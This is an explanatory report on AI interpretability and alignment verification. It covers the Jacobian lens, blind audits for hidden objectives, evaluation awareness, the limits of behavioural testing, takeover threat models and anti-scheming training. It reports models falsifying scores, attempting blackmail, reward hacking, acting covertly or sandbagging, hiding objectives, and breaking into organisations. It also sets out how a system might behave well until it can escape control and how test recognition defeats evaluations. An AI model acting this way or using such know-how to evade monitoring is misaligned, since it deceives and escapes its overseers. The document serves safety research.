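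In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was less monitorable than its earlier models. A chain of thought with nothing alarming in it is therefore weaker evidence about Astra than about its predecessors, though this doesn't mean that Astra has a hidden objective. If later models are less monitorable still, the evidence that is easiest to obtain will get worse as the systems get more capable.

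### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens is a method for reading concepts that a model uses but does not write down. Gurnee's team at Anthropic based it on the idea that if a pattern of internal activity makes a model more likely to say "spider" later, across many unrelated texts, the pattern probably represents spiders.

At each layer, a model has a list of numbers $h$ for every word it has read. A small change to one of these numbers affects the numbers at the last layer, both for the same word and for later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these effects. The researchers calculated it for a thousand texts and took the average:

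$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ is the position of the word whose numbers change, and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. Suppose raising one number by 0.01 raises another at the last layer by 0.03 in a text about spiders and by 0.01 in a text about football. The effects are 3 and 1 per unit, so the average is 2. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves what a pattern generally makes the model likely to say.

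To read $h$, the researchers multiply it by this average table and pass the result through the model's own output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $W_U$ has a row of numbers for every word in the vocabulary, which gives each word a score. The function norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

For a tiny example, take a vocabulary of two words, "the" with the row $(1, 0)$ and "spider" with the row $(0, 1)$, and ignore the rescaling. Let

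$$h = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With the lens, "spider" scores 2 and "the" scores 1, so "spider" gets a probability of 73%. Without $J$, "the" would score 2 and "spider" 0. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J$. It works fairly well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, where the model represents concepts differently.

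*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the Jacobian lens and the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt began a sentence about "the animal that spins webs". "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 with the Jacobian lens, while "spider" became visible with the logit lens only after layer 26.

A readout is a ranked list of words, which people then have to interpret. These are some examples from Anthropic's models:

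| What the model was doing | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Copying a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2 | arithmetic, nine, seven |
| Calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21, then 42, then 49 |
| Reading fabricated search results | fake, injection, fraud |
| Falsifying a performance score instead of improving the system | manipulation, realistic |

The last example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. "Manipulation" appeared as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" appeared as it decided to make the edit.

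### Whether the words affect what the model does

A word in a readout could be a by-product that has no influence on the answer. To test this, Gurnee's team exchanged one concept for another inside the model:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h.$$

The two columns of $V$ are the directions for the two concepts, and $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, measures how much of each concept $h$ contains. The function $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If $h$ contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap gives it 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and changes nothing else.

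When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. After this swap, it answered 6. On 50 questions with a similar unspoken intermediate step, a swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A harder test used the same swap for several questions. For example, replacing France with China had to change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

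These results show that the decoded concepts often take part in the model's reasoning, but that some behaviour does not depend on them. When the researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

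The team uses the name J-space for the part of the model's activity that the lens can describe. This is the activity that can be made by adding together a small number of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. *J-Space* warns against reading this as 10% of the model's information, because variance measures how much the activity varies, not how important it is.

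In a further experiment on 90 questions, the researchers built a representation of the unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers also prevented it from altering the J-space. For this kind of question, a small, readable part of the activity has most of the effect on the answer. It is still unknown whether the same is true of decisions about what to pursue.

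### What the lens misses

The lens has one direction for each token, the word or fragment of a word that a model handles as a single unit. Many concepts have no token of their own. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to combine. An unfamiliar objective might not match any short list of words.

The lists also don't show how the concepts are related. If "reward" and "cheating" appear together, the model could be planning to cheat, trying to avoid it or noticing that someone else has cheated. Gurnee and colleagues have tried to recover more of this structure with an "oracle lens", which uses two additional trained models to produce whole phrases. At an innocuous point in the blackmail emails, it produced "personal leverage over him", which is much clearer than "black". However, the oracle lens takes a lot of resources, and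 its phrases accounted for only 31% of an adjusted measure of variance.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Those layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may be unable to read them. Even in later layers, some readouts make no sense to the researchers.

The Spanish passage points to what may be the most serious gap in monitoring the J-space. If a model can write Spanish without using the concept "Spanish", it may also be able to carry out a well-practised bad behaviour without any word that reveals it appearing there. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that such monitoring is sufficient.

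*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses from several outside experts invited by Anthropic, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the original work. They regard reading the J-space as a crucial aid to alignment. But they also recall an earlier finding that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them, and people have similar blind spots about their own thinking.

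Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. This matters because the original experiments were on Anthropic's own models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Nanda expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses and to produce many false positives. He wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in a given investigation, though he adds that almost no interpretability method can be relied on to help every time.

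Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness and welfare are more hopeful about discovering models' aims in particular. They argue that reading the J-space could quickly improve our understanding of models as agents if models use it to weigh options against their goals. The experiments so far mostly concern facts, sums and rhymes, so it is still uncertain whether models use the J-space this way.

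One experiment comes closer to identifying a model's preferences. Gurnee's team asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made it begin its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout of its internal activity, much more so than when the answer began with the preferred option. In 88% of cases the model still argued for the rejected option, so a reader would have seen no objection in its answer. The result connects internal activity to a choice the model had made, but a preference between two outcomes is much narrower than an objective that guides everything a system does.

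### Readouts from models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models whose faults they already knew. One was Anthropic's model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and then became misaligned more broadly. They gave it 40 ordinary programming requests and forced its replies to begin with "I". At that point, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the readout, even for requests that mentioned no test. Essentially no such words appeared for a comparison model without the training that led to the cheating.

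Some of this signal may reflect what the model had read about rather than what it was trying to do. The words were already common after the model had read documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat. Reinforcement learning made them more common, and later safety training made them less common. The lens showed no signal on requests unrelated to programming. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the finding as a malicious goal that was evident even when the model wasn't acting on it, which is a clearer conclusion than the evidence supports.

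The second model had learned the claim that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. Its planted objective was to satisfy these biases without telling the user. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 in its readouts even when someone only asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared in the readouts of a version without the objective.

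However, the researchers knew which words to count. Most of the words on the list were ordinary terms such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and an investigator with no suspicions might have overlooked the two that mattered. Comparing the list with one from the normal version would have made those two stand out, but this was possible only because a normal version existed.

### Models that recognise a test

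A model's behaviour in tests is poor evidence about its objective if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The readouts from the blackmail test contained "fake" and "fictional" as well as "leverage". Gurnee and colleagues suppressed a set of related directions, including those for "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", to find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour.

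The share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from none. It still refused in the great majority of runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong. Recognising the test therefore wasn't the only reason for its good behaviour, but it had kept the ordinary test from revealing that the model would sometimes attempt blackmail.

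This is the best evidence in the paper that a decoded concept can change what a model appears to be aiming at. The intervention is fairly crude, though, because a model may also use concepts such as "scenario" and "experiment" to reason about the consequences of an action. Some of the blackmail may therefore have come from worse reasoning rather than from a loss of suspicion.

The lens also helped explain a feature found with a sparse autoencoder. Most of the texts that strongly activated this feature looked like technical writing, so a researcher might have labelled it a technical-writing feature. The lens instead gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the texts turned out to include hoaxes and April Fools' papers. When the researchers suppressed the feature during the blackmail test, the model called the situation a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

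To measure evaluation awareness across many tests, the team developed a simple score. It compares how strongly the lens points to "fictional" and "simulation" with how strongly it points to a hundred unrelated nouns. They applied it to Claude Opus 4.6:

- In 11 sets of tests, rewriting the prompts to look like real use lowered the score every time, and the drop was statistically significant in 8.
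- Of 16 evaluations, 12 scored higher than real programming sessions inside Anthropic, and 10 scored higher than real conversations there.

Developers could use such a score to find and improve tests that look artificial. It is less suitable as an alarm. The researchers checked it against a natural-language autoencoder, which translates internal activity into sentences. The autoencoder found unspoken evaluation awareness at only 198 of about 94,000 points in Opus 4.6's transcripts. If you pick one of those points and one of the others at random, the lens score is higher for the first about 85% of the time. But a threshold that caught 80% of the 198 points and wrongly flagged 25% of the others would produce about 158 correct alarms and more than 23,000 false ones. The word "fictional" can also appear simply because someone is discussing a novel.

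### Audits in which the investigators do not know the answer

A fairer test of these methods is a blind audit, in which one group plants an objective and another has to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using the model that satisfies the supposed biases of reward models. They had trained it to conceal this objective, so asking it wasn't enough.

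Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find the objective.

The result is encouraging for developers, who have the kind of access the successful teams had, but less so for outside auditors, who often don't. It also doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability, because the training data included documents that described the biases, and a team that found those documents already had most of the answer.

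*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour and used an AI agent as the investigator. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model. In the earlier audit, only the team limited to prompts failed. The results may differ partly because an agent can send far more prompts than a person, or because it is worse at using the internal evidence.

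In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues also gave the Jacobian lens to an AI investigator. The investigator received six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what had happened inside the model, and had to decide whether each claim was true. With the lens, it did about as well as with the natural-language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts and clearly worse on the other two. In one of these two, the model answered 42 to a request for an odd number, after seeing a reward function that rewarded even numbers. The investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with the autoencoder, because the lens's list of words was too vague to establish what the model had recognised.

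This audit was not blind, because the investigator was given the right questions, whereas the teams in 2025 had to think of them. The researchers had also taken the correct answers from earlier work with the autoencoder, which gave that method an advantage and would have hidden any of its mistakes that also appeared in those answers.

### Why a planted objective may be easier to find

Every audit of this kind needs an objective that somebody already knows, because otherwise nobody could check the auditors' findings. An objective that nobody knows about, which is the kind that matters for loss of control, may be harder to find.

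Researchers often plant an objective by training a model on text that describes it. The description gives the model words for the objective, which the Jacobian lens can then detect. In *AuditBench*, models trained on such documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour. An objective that develops through reinforcement learning might come with no description, as when the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right without any text in its training describing that objective.

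Planting an objective also gives researchers a clean comparison between the altered model and the normal one. Gurnee and colleagues could look for words that appeared only in the altered model. Developers can compare a commercial model with its earlier versions, but those may already have the same fault, and thousands of harmless things will have changed as well. Investigators in a blind audit also know that something has probably been planted, whereas a developer's staff have to decide how long to keep looking when there may be nothing to find.

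There are reasons to expect the opposite in some cases. Marks and colleagues trained their model to keep its objective secret, but a model that acquires an objective by accident may not have been trained to hide it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their aims at length. A strong objective that affects everything a system does should also leave more traces in its behaviour than a tendency to add chocolate to recipes.

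The difference matters when an audit finds nothing. Suppose that before the audit there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they would find such an objective 75% of the time, the success rate of the four teams, then a clean result reduces the chance to

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.25}{0.20 \times 0.25 + 0.80} \approx 6\%.$$

If auditors would find an unplanted objective only 20% of the time, the chance that the model has one is still about 17% after the same clean result. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth. To measure it, researchers would need cases in which a real unintended objective came to light some other way, so they could check whether an audit would have found it first. Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could supply such cases if companies keep the models and let auditors examine them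 without knowing what the models did.

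## Whether safety requires understanding the internals

If an audit could easily miss an objective that nobody planted, developers can either refuse to rely on a very capable system until they understand how it works, or rely on it because it has behaved well so far. People rely on most of the things and people around them because of past behavior, but researchers disagree about whether doing so with a superintelligence would be reckless.

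### The case for understanding first

MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so nobody can work out what a system will do once it is far more capable. An engineer who knows the strength of a bridge's steel can calculate whether it will carry a lorry twice as heavy as any that has crossed it, but someone who has only watched lorries cross can't.

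Many people who are less pessimistic also compare developing AI to growing something. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, for example, makes this comparison in *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

Amodei makes a milder case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He expects AI systems to become central to the economy and national security, and calls it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work", though he doesn't claim that a model we don't understand will be lethal. His main worry is deception. He writes that testing a model's behaviour to find out whether it deceives people is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You may learn something from the answer, but you can't rely on it.

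Training may teach a model to look aligned when it isn't, so Amodei wants interpretability to serve as a check that plays no part in training. He advises against training models on what interpretability tools find, and against repeating the check too often during one production run. Suppose a check misses a dangerous objective 10% of the time, and a developer retrains a model until a version passes. If 20 versions all have a dangerous objective and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

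In the same essay, Amodei wrote that nobody had evidence of dangerous behaviour emerging naturally, and that interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun". The attack on Hugging Face has since provided some of that evidence, although the agents were trying to pass a test rather than gain power. Investigators found this evidence without interpreting the models' internals.

### Things people trust without understanding them

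Some kinds of trust do not require mechanistic understanding. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the 1970s. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still argue about how they work. Blind people trust guide dogs, and passengers trust pilots, without examining their brains. Amodei himself lists economies and human brain development among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

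In each of these cases, though, something else makes up for the missing explanation. A drug trial is informative because pharmacies sell the same pill that was tested, and it has the same effect whether or not anyone is watching. If rare side effects turn up later, regulators can withdraw it. A guide dog could never overpower human society. We have a lifetime's experience of other people, who are much like us, and nearly everyone we trust remains weaker than the rest of us together. A good record means less when that stops being true, since some rulers who governed decently while others could remove them became tyrants once nobody could.

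Engineers have also made many machines safe before they had a full theory of them. When boilers exploded and aircraft crashed, investigators found out why, and the next design was better. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), traditional methods of hazard analysis work best when someone can trace a failure to a broken part and the system doesn't learn or develop new capabilities. AI systems may not meet these conditions. Barrett and colleagues adapt an alternative from other safety-critical industries, in which analysts treat the machine and the people around it as one control system and look for ways control can fail even if every part works as intended. They leave open whether this method could be applied to a superintelligence.

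### What ten thousand clean tests establish

Suppose that a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003,$$

or about 3 in 10,000. In general, $n$ clean tests give a bound of about $3/n$. If people use the model a billion times a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300,000 failures a day. The model may be far better than that, but the tests alone don't establish it. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean tests.

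Whether this matters depends on the failure. Even one action that ends human control is too many, but a company can tolerate 300,000 clumsy answers a day, and users' complaints about many of them help it improve the model.

The calculated bound is also too low if the tests resemble one another. Ten thousand variations on 100 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would put the bound at about 3%.

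A bigger problem is that the bound holds only if later use has the same mix of situations as the tests. For example, a model might always fail at one kind of request that makes up a millionth of the pool from which the test prompts are drawn. The 10,000 tests would then have a 99% chance of missing the problem, but the model would fail every time for a new customer who sent only requests of that kind.

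### Two objectives that agree on every test

Developers can deal with an unusual request by adding it to the tests once they think of it. They have no such remedy if two objectives lead to the same behaviour in every test they can run. Let $A$ be the objective of helping people, and $B$ that of helping people only for as long as they can switch the system off. After test results $D$, the odds between them are

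$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If both objectives would produce the same results, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the odds don't change. Someone who thought $A$ nine times as likely as $B$ before the tests should still think so after a million of them. The tests do rule out every objective that would have produced different results, which may be most of the bad ones.

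*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this argument. It assumes that a system can pick up clues to whether someone is evaluating it, and that the possible objectives include some that agree in the evaluation and diverge elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the second assumption. The result is correct, but it doesn't establish how likely the divergent objectives are. That depends on the starting odds, $P(A)/P(B)$, which have to come from something other than test results, such as knowledge of how training works or what is inside the model.

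### The step to systems that people cannot stop

People can stop the system during testing, but once it is capable enough, they can no longer stop it in use. This difference between testing and use is much harder to remove than the others.

Suppose a system's objective gives it 1 for cooperating with people, 10 for a successful takeover and 0 for a failed one. A takeover is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 10%. In tests where the chance is 1%, the system behaves like one that would never attempt a takeover. As its capability grows, the chance can rise to 9% without any change in its behaviour, but at 11% it attempts a takeover. Developers can't include that situation in their tests, because a system that really had a good chance of taking over would no longer be in a test, and failing the test would mean an actual catastrophe.

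Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but after launch they can't reach it to repair a fault that appears only in space.

Developers can try to fake the opportunity by making a system believe that it could escape when it couldn't. This works only if the system doesn't recognise the trick, and current models often recognise tests. The example also assumes a system that has a steady objective, plans far ahead and judges its chances accurately. If future systems are as inconsistent over long tasks as today's are, few will wait for a good opportunity to escape.

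For a system that does fit the description, people need some reason to expect good behaviour in conditions they have never observed. Reading the objective from the model's internals would give them one, and so would a good enough theory of training, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Nobody has such a theory for large networks, so it isn't an alternative to interpretability yet, but the possibility of one means that safety doesn't strictly require decoding each model.

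### Reasons to expect good behaviour to carry over

The argument about objectives $A$ and $B$ proves less than it may seem to, because someone could raise the same objection to any prediction. Every observation so far is compatible with the hypothesis that aspirin will become poisonous next Tuesday, but we ignore that hypothesis because it is arbitrary. Critics of the argument about loss of control can treat objective $B$ in much the same way. Networks do often generalise well. For example, chat models fine-tuned mainly on English conversations usually follow instructions in other languages too. But $B$ is less arbitrary than the aspirin hypothesis, because a system has a reason to behave differently once nobody can stop it.

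The mistakes of weaker systems are a better reason for optimism. In the example above, the system behaved perfectly until its chance of success passed 10%, which required it to estimate that chance correctly from the beginning. An earlier, weaker system might have a 1% chance, believe it had 20%, and try. People would stop it and learn its objective. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misjudged their situation badly and gave this kind of warning. The worst case can happen only if systems become good at hiding a wrong objective before any of them reveals it.

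Developers could also misread the warning. If they retrain a system until its clumsy attempts to escape control stop, they may have corrected its objective, or they may have taught it to judge better when an attempt would succeed. The attempts would stop in either case, so developers would have to look beyond the behaviour they had just trained to find out which had happened.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on a popular podcast. One pair it compares is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects gradual development in which countermeasures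 follow each breakthrough, as they have throughout history. Yampolskiy answers that an existential risk allows no second chance, and that guaranteeing safety would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more.

Yampolskiy's standard is too high to settle the matter. No technology comes with such a guarantee, and the lack of one doesn't make disaster likely. But in all of LeCun's precedents, people survived the first failure and could respond to it, so these cases can't show what would happen if the first serious failure left no one able to respond.

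### Whether interpretability would be more reliable

Even if behaviour is poor evidence, a model's internals may not be better evidence. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) criticises his former view that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The argument for that view is that a deceptive system can say whatever people want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its own computation. Nanda replies that people who argue this demand rigour from behavioural tests but excuse interpretability's errors, which are large even when a model isn't trying to hide anything.

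Nanda also doubts on general grounds that anyone can be very confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. He takes high reliability to mean roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he expects neither approach to reach it for a superintelligence without a breakthrough. A breakthrough might come from large numbers of AI systems that do research but are not yet superintelligent, though he says he can't predict what they would find.

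Part of the difficulty is proving that a model contains nothing dangerous. If researchers understand 99% of it, the dangerous part may be in the remaining 1%. In the discussion below Nanda's post, one reader suggested running only the part that researchers understand, so that the unexplained part couldn't do any harm. Another reader objected that existing explanations cover perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they describe. A model rebuilt from such incomplete explanations would hardly be useful, and it might still contain something that researchers had misunderstood.

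*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Nanda disagrees. He wants developers to combine many imperfect methods, and values interpretability partly because it may fail in different cases from the others. For example, if behavioural tests miss 30% of dangerous objectives, internal checks miss 20%, and the misses are independent, both methods miss only 6%. But if the tests also miss every objective that the internal checks miss, both methods miss 20%, so the tests add nothing to the internal checks.

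Nanda's argument is a reason not to rely on interpretability alone, but it doesn't make testing more trustworthy. If reliable safeguards remain unavailable, he sees three options: not to build a superintelligence, to hope that AI researchers find better methods first, or to deploy one without fully reliable safeguards and "roll the dice". On the third option, he is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than one might expect from his criticism of interpretability, though he is much less certain of the outcome.

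### Proofs that nobody can verify alignment in general

Some researchers use the theory of computation to argue that no amount of testing or understanding could settle whether an arbitrary system is aligned. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the basic result. It appeared in a journal the next year as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

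No program can read the complete code of any AI system and always determine correctly whether all its outputs will be acceptable. If such a verifier existed, someone could write a system that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code and produces unacceptable outputs exactly when the verifier approves it. The verifier would be wrong about that system whether it approved or rejected it. Henry Rice published the general result, now called Rice's theorem, in 1953: no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

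The proof rules out a verifier that works for *every* system, but it doesn't rule out verifying a particular one, as Melo and colleagues emphasise. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses related theorems to make the much stronger claim that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. The same theorems apply to the languages used to write payroll software, yet most payroll software is predictable enough to pay people the right amount. The verifier in the proof also has the system's entire code, so the proof gives no reason to prefer reading internals to testing, or the reverse.

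Melo and colleagues propose building only systems that are certain to stop. An ordinary network does a fixed number of calculations for each output, so a checker could in principle try every input. There are $2^L$ possible inputs of $L$ bits. For $L = 100$, the equivalent of a dozen or so letters of text, a computer that checked a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years. Even $2^{80}$ steps, which Melo and colleagues give as an example of a tractable number, would take that computer 38 million years. They therefore mention two methods that need less computation. One divides the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves simply and checks each region. The other has a "judge" program examine every output and replace any bad one with a harmless default.

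An agent makes this harder, because it runs a network in a loop and may never stop. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. This makes the question decidable again, though the answer may still take far too long to compute. They also concede that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. A programmer can easily specify that an output must be a number between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to specify that a plan for running a power grid must not harm anyone.

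Other results concern how long verification takes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard, even for simple networks that always stop. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-hard problems that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Many NP-hard problems are still manageable in the cases people care about, and the paper notes that some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

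In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that checking one fixed system isn't enough if the system can rewrite itself. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. He thinks a second AI supervising the first doesn't help, because a supervisor good enough for the job would itself need verifying. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate of safety.

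A changing system could be kept safe by allowing only changes that come with a proof of safety, so that conclusion is too strong if it means that such a system can never be safe. Checking a proof is easy compared with finding one, but this procedure would reject safe changes that nobody had managed to prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita rightly calls such restrictions sacrifices, though building inspectors make the same sacrifice when they refuse a permit for a house that might well have stood. The theorems don't establish how much useful capability would be left. For today's large models, the more immediate obstacle is that nobody can state the property to be proved.

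### Whether understanding is keeping up

Amodei described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models, and set Anthropic the goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, wrote that auditing models was "starting to get really hard". VandeHei and Allen quote him as adding that auditors would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to keep up. Existing methods appear to be falling behind the models, though Anthropic may still meet its goal.

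Techedt's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping* reports on a 2026 editorial in *Science* by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Lausanne. They argue that AI may soon advance faster than people's ability to understand and oversee it, even as AI tools get better at analysing and predicting people. This imbalance would weaken behavioural tests in particular, because a system could then predict what its testers will check.

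In 2025, Amodei was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both happen at the earliest of these dates, such AI will arrive four years before interpretability can reliably diagnose it. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability.

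## Training methods meant to instil the intended objective

If very capable systems arrive before anyone can tell what their objectives are, developers will have to rely mostly on training. The usual method fits a reward model to human choices between answers, without using the reasons for those choices. Newer methods try to supply the reasons or give more help to the people and models that judge the answers.

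### Written principles

Anthropic trains its models on a document it calls a constitution. In the first version of the method, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022), a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and these comparisons replaced human choices about harmlessness in training the reward model. Human raters judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human choices alone. The constitution was then a short list, but in January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer one that also explains the reasons for its principles.

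In the 2022 method, the model still had to infer the principles from examples of good answers. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, teaches a model to recall the rules and reason from them:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant rules, and writes out its reasoning about them before it answers.
2. A second model, which also has the rules, discards the poor examples.
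3. The developers delete the rules from the remaining examples and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without them.
4. In reinforcement learning, a judge model that can read the rules scores new answers.

For instance, if a user asks how to get into a locked phone, such a model might recall a rule against helping thieves, consider that the user may own the phone, and suggest the manufacturer's recovery procedure.

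Written principles help with outer misalignment because developers can state what they want more precisely than raters can convey it by choosing between answers. They help less with inner misalignment, because a model that aims to be honest and one that aims to look honest to the judge can write the same reasoning, and training will reward both.

### The 2025 stress test

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to find out whether deliberative alignment can stop a model from secretly working against its instructions. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues wrote a short set of principles forbidding covert actions and strategic deception, and trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason from those principles. They then counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately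 doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Both rates fell about thirtyfold on tasks the models had not practised. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was testing them. The researchers found that this recognition made covert actions rarer, so they couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

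An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a trained model recognises 95% of tests. It acts covertly in 0.1% of the situations it takes for tests and in 5% of those it takes for real. The measured rate would be

$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 5\% \approx 0.3\%,$$

but in real use, if the model knew that the situation was real, the rate would be 5%. Nobody knows the true figures for o3 or o4-mini. The researchers also recommend trying such training on models that already have a misaligned goal, since a system might acquire one before it learns the principles.

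Both models are now old, and more recent evidence on alignment training is mixed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. In its later assessment of such incidents, Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has decreased from one production model to the next, and suggests that newer training environments caused the decrease. It also admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

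### Training on a question that nobody asks

Counterfactual reflection training works less directly, by changing what a model would say about a situation if asked. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that a model reasons silently with concepts it is ready to put into words. If so, the training should also change how the model acts in that situation, even when nobody asks it to say anything.

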